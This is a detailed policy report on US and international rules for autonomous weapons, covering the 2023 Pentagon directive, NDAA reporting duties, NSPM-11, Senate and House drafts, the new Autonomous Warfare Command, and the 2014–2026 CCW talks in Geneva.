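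The Pentagon had also removed several uses of the word "control". The 2012 directive warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 one does not, though designers must still guard against outsiders interfering with a weapon. The official said people had kept asking what control meant and how it differed from judgment. But Human Rights Watch wanted the word kept because control includes physically stopping a weapon as well as exercising judgment.

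It also objected that the directive now asks for "sufficient confidence" that weapons are robust, while the old one sought to "ensure" it. Klare counted six uses of the new phrase. The new wording is weaker but more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that software never fails. But the Pentagon has not said how much confidence is sufficient, just as it has never said what level of judgment is appropriate.

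The larger disagreement was over whether officials should be able to approve any weapon they think fit. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive lets senior officials approve such weapons, and lets the deputy secretary waive their review when the military need is urgent. Mary Wareham, of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

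### What Congress gets to know

The Pentagon does not say which weapons have gone through the senior review, or whether any have. The official at the January 2023 briefing said only that staff were "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether the directive required a review. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. It also knew of no Pentagon statement denying this. It mentioned Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis that might eventually qualify as such weapons.

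Congress has obtained more information through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, list three steps:

- The act for fiscal 2024 made the Pentagon brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 required yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that had received a waiver.
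- The act for fiscal 2026 required written notice of each waiver within 30 days.

The last of these, section 1061, requires the notice to describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The duty to give notice also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09.

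This closes part of the gap that critics found in the 2012 policy. But the notices go to the committees, not the public, and a weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees hear of it. Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, add that the Pentagon does not have to report when a waiver runs past its expected end. They want Congress to require an update when that happens.

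Section 1061 also does not affect weapons that never needed a waiver because the Pentagon classed them as semi-autonomous. In 2015, Mark Gubrud gave the example of the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can pick one ship out of a fleet. According to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, senators want to spend $1.5 billion on more of these missiles and one other type. The 2023 directive calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Those documents would answer Gubrud's question about the missile, but section 1061 does not require the Pentagon to send them to anyone.

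### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In his strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the extent to which an AI system does what people want.

A use can be lawful even if Pentagon policy does not allow it. The department can change or waive Directive 3000.09, which does not permanently ban any weapon. A supplier that accepted any lawful use would therefore have to rely on the Pentagon's rules to keep its model out of a badly tested autonomous weapon. Trump ordered an update of those rules five months later.

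The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

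A serious argument for the Pentagon's side is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how a country fights, while a company does not. The maker of a model that forces depend on could also object to its use in the middle of a war. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the government to own the software that will coordinate drones, partly to protect the military from "CEO-level decisions".

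The maker of a model may know its weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a contract term lets the maker act on that knowledge. On some accounts of meaningful human control, the people who design a weapon can also share responsibility for its effects. But a contract term is a crude tool because it covers only one supplier, and the Pentagon can turn to another.

The dispute also depended on the meaning of "fully autonomous weapon". Claude reportedly suggested targets through Maven in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. If a person approved each strike, this use did not meet the Pentagon's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and a ban on such weapons would not have prevented it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in April that the public debate was focused on the wrong issue. It held that the urgent issue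 was the spread of modern AI into many more military tasks, because weapons that attack without supervision were nothing new.

### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), ordering the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

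A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this fast. The 2012 directive stood almost unchanged for a decade while machine learning transformed what a cheap drone could recognise. But rules that change every year are also easier to loosen, and engineers who spend five years building a weapon may have to meet several versions of them. The memorandum's stated aims include AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Bondar and Mande add that it places accountability at every level of command and requires controllability, meaning that people can monitor and correct an AI system.

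The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December no updated directive had appeared in public, so the 2023 version was still the latest one that outsiders could read. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new text and withheld it. Withholding it would be unusual, since the Pentagon published both earlier versions. If the directive has changed, the 2024 law entitles the defence committees to a briefing within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

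### A doctrine that looks ahead

Three weeks after the memorandum, news reports described a change in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which guides how commanders choose what to attack. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) (roughly, "Media: Pentagon allows AI a greater role in future military target selection") briefly describes the change. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was summarising Western press reports about an internal document, so its wording deserves some caution.

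By that account, the doctrine says that people initiate actions under the current rules, but it raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The stated reason is that the speed of future wars and the success of rivals may force the United States to use fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision followed several years of study and drew on lessons from a range of situations.

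If the summary is accurate, the change is from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The phrase "under human control" covers both, so it does not distinguish between them. The doctrine apparently treats the change as a future possibility and does not order it.

### The Senate committee's definition

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but tried to say what that takes. The language came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the main text. As Liang describes the draft, an autonomous weapon or military AI system would have to:

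- allow human operators to supervise it;
- give them a way to intervene or end what it is doing;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control;
- supply enough data for people to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with the law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The record-keeping requirement could make the most difference. After an American air strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq in 2024, the military could not say whether any particular strike had relied on machine learning. Records of how a system chose its targets would let investigators find out. The committee also wanted a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give researchers figures they now lack on real weapons.

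The rules on intervention would be harder to apply. Taken literally, they would rule out a munition like the Harpy, which nobody can call back, and perhaps any drone built to finish its attack after jamming cuts the link. But they might do little about a gun whose operator has half a second to use a veto, because that operator has a way to intervene. Liang's account of the draft doesn't mention how much time a person must have.

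Deveraux (2026) had argued for almost the opposite approach in an Army War College monograph in January. Deveraux wanted the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do once an autonomous weapon is active, and to define what appropriate judgment means across the whole engagement. That approach suits weapons whose crews make their important decisions before launch, but it gives less protection when the situation changes afterwards, which is the danger the Senate's rules address. A law could require both careful planning and a way to stop the weapon, with exceptions for weapons that fly only briefly.

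The draft would also write the senior review into law, but it does not mention the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban. It would also require the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The administration was meanwhile asking to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

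The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also wanted a study of whether AI was eroding soldiers' essential skills, a question John Hawley had raised long before in his work on Patriot.

The House draft is less strict. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. That would help settle who is accountable for a mistake, but it would let the Pentagon decide how much those people must know or be able to do.

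The full House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a Senate version that still had only committee approval. There was no sign of a final act by early December, so the Senate's definition of human judgment was still a proposal.

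### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In late 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with a budget of $225 million, to replace Replicator, an earlier drone-buying programme. For fiscal 2027 it asked for about $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. Hegseth told Congress in April that a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, one that sits beneath an existing command, would follow shortly. The senators preferred a full command under a four-star general, as Novelly reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

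Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is close to what the senators had proposed, on 30 September in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Vincent (2026) writes in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is meant to bring together and improve the military's drone operations. The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. The team's chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who was running the Pentagon's innovation unit.

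West and his deputy set out a timetable on 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the main dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump a choice of commander |
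| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new unified command needs authority from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The command might therefore start work before Congress has agreed on its role or the rules for its weapons.

The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. It does not mention human judgment. This omission may matter little, because Directive 3000.09 binds the combatant commands regardless of their mission statements. The commands must use weapons as the reviewers approved them, and they need new approval before modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

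The new command could improve human supervision. Hawley found that the army kept moving Patriot soldiers to other jobs before they became expert, and a career in robotics would let operators stay long enough to learn how their systems fail. One command could also combine work on doctrine and training, which the directive assigns to both the services and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But a commander whose success depends on how many drones the force deploys, and how soon, has little reason to welcome a slow review. In 2012, when the military was buying far fewer unmanned systems, the Defense Science Board found that the services had rushed them to war without formal testing.

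### Software, target groups and ground combat

The order to update the directive prompted proposals about what the new text should cover. Bondar and Mande propose redefining an autonomous weapon to include software, so that the term covers any agent, whether in a munition or commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They argue that because the Pentagon already defines autonomy by what people and machines do, the directive should cover the program that chooses a building as a target as well as the drone that strikes it.

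The main benefit would be testing. Software that directs attacks would need trials in realistic conditions, a legal review, controls that its users can understand, and evidence that people can exercise judgment over it. But the definition would miss much of the software in use today. Maven, for example, does not engage targets without further human intervention, because a person reportedly makes the final decision on each one. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording would include Maven, but perhaps also a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. If the aim is to cover software like Maven, the Pentagon would do better to make software that proposes targets a separate category.

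They also recommend starting to experiment with autonomy now, in American exercises. They argue that Russia is learning from every attack in Ukraine and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It is better to discover a weapon's faults on a training ground than in a war. The directive is not much of an obstacle, because it does not require senior review for early research and does not count exercises as fielding. The harder problem is that a training ground contains few of the buses, tractors and refugees that cause mistakes elsewhere, so good results there could give false confidence.

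Just Security argues that the existing definitions are mostly sound but too imprecise in borderline cases. Its best example concerns the rule that the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" as a whole. A brigade sees a formation of enemy tanks and sends a swarm of drones to attack it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The definitions don't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

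The search could be large. A tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of

π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres.

Any tank the drones find there might belong to a different unit or no longer be taking part in the fighting. The directive does not let an operator select a whole model of tank, but letting the drones attack every tank within 314 square kilometres would have much the same effect. One remedy would be to make a selection expire after a set time or once the group has broken up. This rule would be simple to write and test, and it would partly address Gubrud's old complaint about weapons that go out to find their own targets.

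Just Security also asks where to place "agentic warfare," a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan and carry out multistep tasks and offer commanders courses of action. Bondar and Mande have a similar concern, but Just Security would sort such systems into clear categories without changing the basic definition.

Ray Ramos would draw the line according to where the fighting happens. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. After 20 hours of fighting, intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

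Ramos thinks that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the evidence, but that a person must make the lethal decision in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from behaviour and context, whereas software compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learnt. Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will enable software to judge such situations as soldiers do. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less ambiguity.

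His own story does not prove his case, because human judgment failed. It also failed in the Australian experiment, where trainees usually shot a stranger who was holding a camera. His argument about responsibility is stronger. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and if an autonomous weapon had made the decision, nobody could have taken responsibility in quite the same way. His argument is also fairly easy to turn into a rule, because the Pentagon could forbid autonomous weapons from selecting people as targets in ground combat and still keep its missile defences.

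His list of safer places is too broad, though. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were operating in structured airspace, and their computers still misclassified aircraft as missiles.

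## International talks on human control of weapons, 2014 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. In May 2014, governments began discussing international rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons considered needlessly cruel or indiscriminate. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's 128 members agreed to spend two more years writing "an instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

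### One objection is enough

The CCW has five protocols, each covering a kind of weapon or hazard, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the countries that accept it. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol or even the start of negotiations on one.

The rule gives each member a veto, so countries that have the weapons have a reason to take part. A weapons treaty achieves little without them. In 1995 the members banned blinding lasers under this rule, before armies had come to rely on them. They could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions, so governments that wanted those bans wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. More than 100 countries joined each one, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

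Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must choose between negotiating within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where Russia or the United States can block strict rules, and negotiating outside it, where either country can ignore them.

### Eleven principles

The members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and governments should review new weapons for legality and guard against terrorists acquiring them. The list also includes principles against describing machines as if they were human and against hampering peaceful technology.

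Under the principle closest to human control, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that a weapon's use complies with the law, but this interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of the weapon's life. An engineer choosing which radio signals a Harpy responds to would count, and so would an operator watching a Phalanx. This broad wording made agreement possible, but it does not specify what anyone has to know or do before an attack.

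The next mandates were also cautious. In December 2021 the members told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, allowing them only where civilians are absent, and requiring human supervisors who could intervene.

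The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) restates the case for banning weapons that target people. The organisation doubts that such weapons could be used in any realistic battle without risking attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces would acquire them. Human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and these weapons cannot try other means first.

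The proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would forbid a turret that fires at body heat but not a munition that recognises a tank, even though the tank has a crew.

Among objects, the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only those that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus temporarily carrying troops, which is much more likely than a tank to change status. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but it could be back in ordinary service by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

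The ban would also forbid the unsupervised turrets that some lawyers defend for border zones without civilians. But soldiers can still surrender in those zones, and a turret would probably not detect the surrender.

### How governments describe the human role

Britain's defence ministry promised in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets would always have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Like the Pentagon, the ministry argued that no single level of control suits every weapon, and it considered existing law sufficient.

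In 2018, China defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon would meet all five conditions. Even the Harpy would fall outside the ban, because it does not learn. China could therefore support a ban on using such weapons while developing almost any autonomous weapon it wanted. It later divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones to ban and "acceptable" ones to regulate. It has also argued that broad limits could hold back civilian technology.

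Russia accepts that people should control weapons but wants each government to decide how. It considers the existing law of war sufficient, though Richard Moyes of Article 36 had pointed out that this law does not clearly limit how long a single attack may last. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the November conference Russia cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

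In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI in general: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and reducing bias. Governability is close to the Pentagon's principle of the same name, but it also calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction". Common principles help allies fight together and trust one another's systems, but NATO's principles are not legally binding on its members.

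The United States promoted a similar non-binding text, its 2023 political declaration on military AI. The first version, in February, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a Pentagon phrase, and for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. US diplomats revised the text by November to attract more governments. The new version dropped both provisions and called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care". More than 50 governments endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. US officials have long argued that voluntary standards are quicker to agree and that autonomy may make attacks more precise, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

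### Votes without a veto

Austria and other supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2023. No country has a veto there, though the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are not binding.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views |
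| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Arranged consultations in New York |
| November 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Urged the Geneva group to finish its elements, with a view to negotiations |

Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first and opposed the third. These majorities are a poor measure of support for a ban, because a government could vote for more discussion without wanting a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that by September 76 countries supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were CCW members, or 55 per cent of the membership.

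### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

From 2024 the expert group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version dated 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Such weapons are covered even if a person set the target parameters.

The draft has two tiers. The first forbids the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. It also forbids attacks whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second regulates the remaining weapons. Its central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that their use and effects comply with international law.

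That phrase combines Britain's "context-appropriate", the Pentagon's "judgment" and the campaigners' "control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates debated its meaning in September 2025. The word "needed" makes human control a way of obeying existing law and not a separate duty, so a government could argue that it had met the requirement whenever an attack turned out to be lawful.

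The measures that follow are more concrete. Governments "should":

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
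- keep it within a set perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These limits address the main danger of a long search better than a general demand for human control does. But the draft contains no figures, so a limit of nine hours and hundreds of square kilometres could satisfy it.

### The cuts of September 2026

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left in the group's last session, in den Bosch circulated a new version of the text. The reception was friendly, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Switzerland called the text a minimum basis for going further, South Korea was ready to accept it, and Russia called it a step in the right direction. The US delegate thought it handled the two-part approach well but wanted to check that it stated the law correctly, especially since countries belong to different treaties.

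In den Bosch had already removed a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing. Under the paragraph's December wording, governments "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties governments already had. Deleting the paragraph avoided the choice between the two words, but Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

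More cuts followed. The table compares earlier wording with what Human Rights Watch and the ICRC reported afterwards.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only "military objects" (December 2025) | The July 2026 draft left out the restriction |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" (December 2025) | Cut |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use (December 2025) | References to design and development cut |
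| Law | International law, especially the law of war (December 2025) | Narrowed to the law of war |
| How the weapon works | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July 2026) | Cut |

The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

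The Pentagon's directive already requires AI in weapons to be traceable and reliable. If the United States was among those objecting to these words, it probably wanted to keep them as national policy rather than make them international standards. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* says that both countries prefer national guidelines and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment.

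The group adopted the report by consensus. Its official date is Friday 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

Before the adoption, he recorded the group's understanding that its definition depends on what a weapon can do, not what it was designed for. As in the Pentagon's directive, an operator can select a particular formation as a "specific group of targets", but not a whole category. A United Nations transcript of the same session shows that some governments thought they were conceding little. Turkey, whose arms industry makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record that the references to human judgment and control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

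Human Rights Watch still thought the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, because it kept the definition, the restrictions and the need for human control and judgment.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 countries that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to doing so.

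Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the closed meetings. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of his account comes from corridor talk, but it shows what the majority gave up:

1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and then a plain "protocol" again.
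3. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". The presumption then disappeared.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States wanted voluntary norms. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether it becomes a protocol or a non-binding framework.

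Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni has a point, since the task has grown from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now an instrument. Losing the word "negotiate" may also matter less than it seems, because Russia could have vetoed the result of formal negotiations too. Losing "protocol" was more serious, because that word would have settled in advance that the rules would be binding. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to write it elsewhere.

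### What the rules would change for weapons in service

Few weapons that militaries have fielded would clearly be illegal under the draft. This table applies the December 2025 version, which is the most detailed on limits, and adds the ICRC's two proposals.

| Weapon | December 2025 draft | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, supervised | Covered, and probably acceptable because it fires briefly, near its ship, and the crew can switch it off | Still acceptable against missiles |
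| Harpy | Covered; needs limits on time and area, and a way to disable or destroy itself | Still allowed against military radars |
| Super aEgis II turret, unsupervised | Covered; "military objects" might exclude people, but that clause later disappeared | Banned from firing at people |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Probably not covered if the pilot picks the target and the software only follows it | No change |
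| V2U without a modem | Covered; needs the same limits as the Harpy | Allowed against tanks, but not people or civilian lorries |
| Maven | Not covered if a person approves each target | No change |

The capability test could extend the rules to weapons they don't currently cover. As in den Bosch interprets it, the test would cover the Super aEgis II whichever mode its owner chose, and probably the Harop too. Governments could no longer avoid the rules by citing the mode a weapon was set to, but they could still dispute what it can do, as the makers of the Kargu-2 did after its reported use in Libya.

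The draft's largest omission is software that proposes targets. Under the draft, governments should reduce automation bias, but only for weapons that can attack without a person's approval. This would not have applied to the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, because they were approving the targets. Governments have discussed military AI more broadly since 2023, at the UN and at a separate series of summits, according to SIPRI, but the Geneva group's mandate is for autonomous weapons.

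The draft would also have done little to help outsiders establish what happened in an attack. It requires governments to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations, but does not require them to publish the results or share a weapon's records. A UN panel investigating another incident like the one involving the Kargu-2 would still depend on what the army involved chose to show it.
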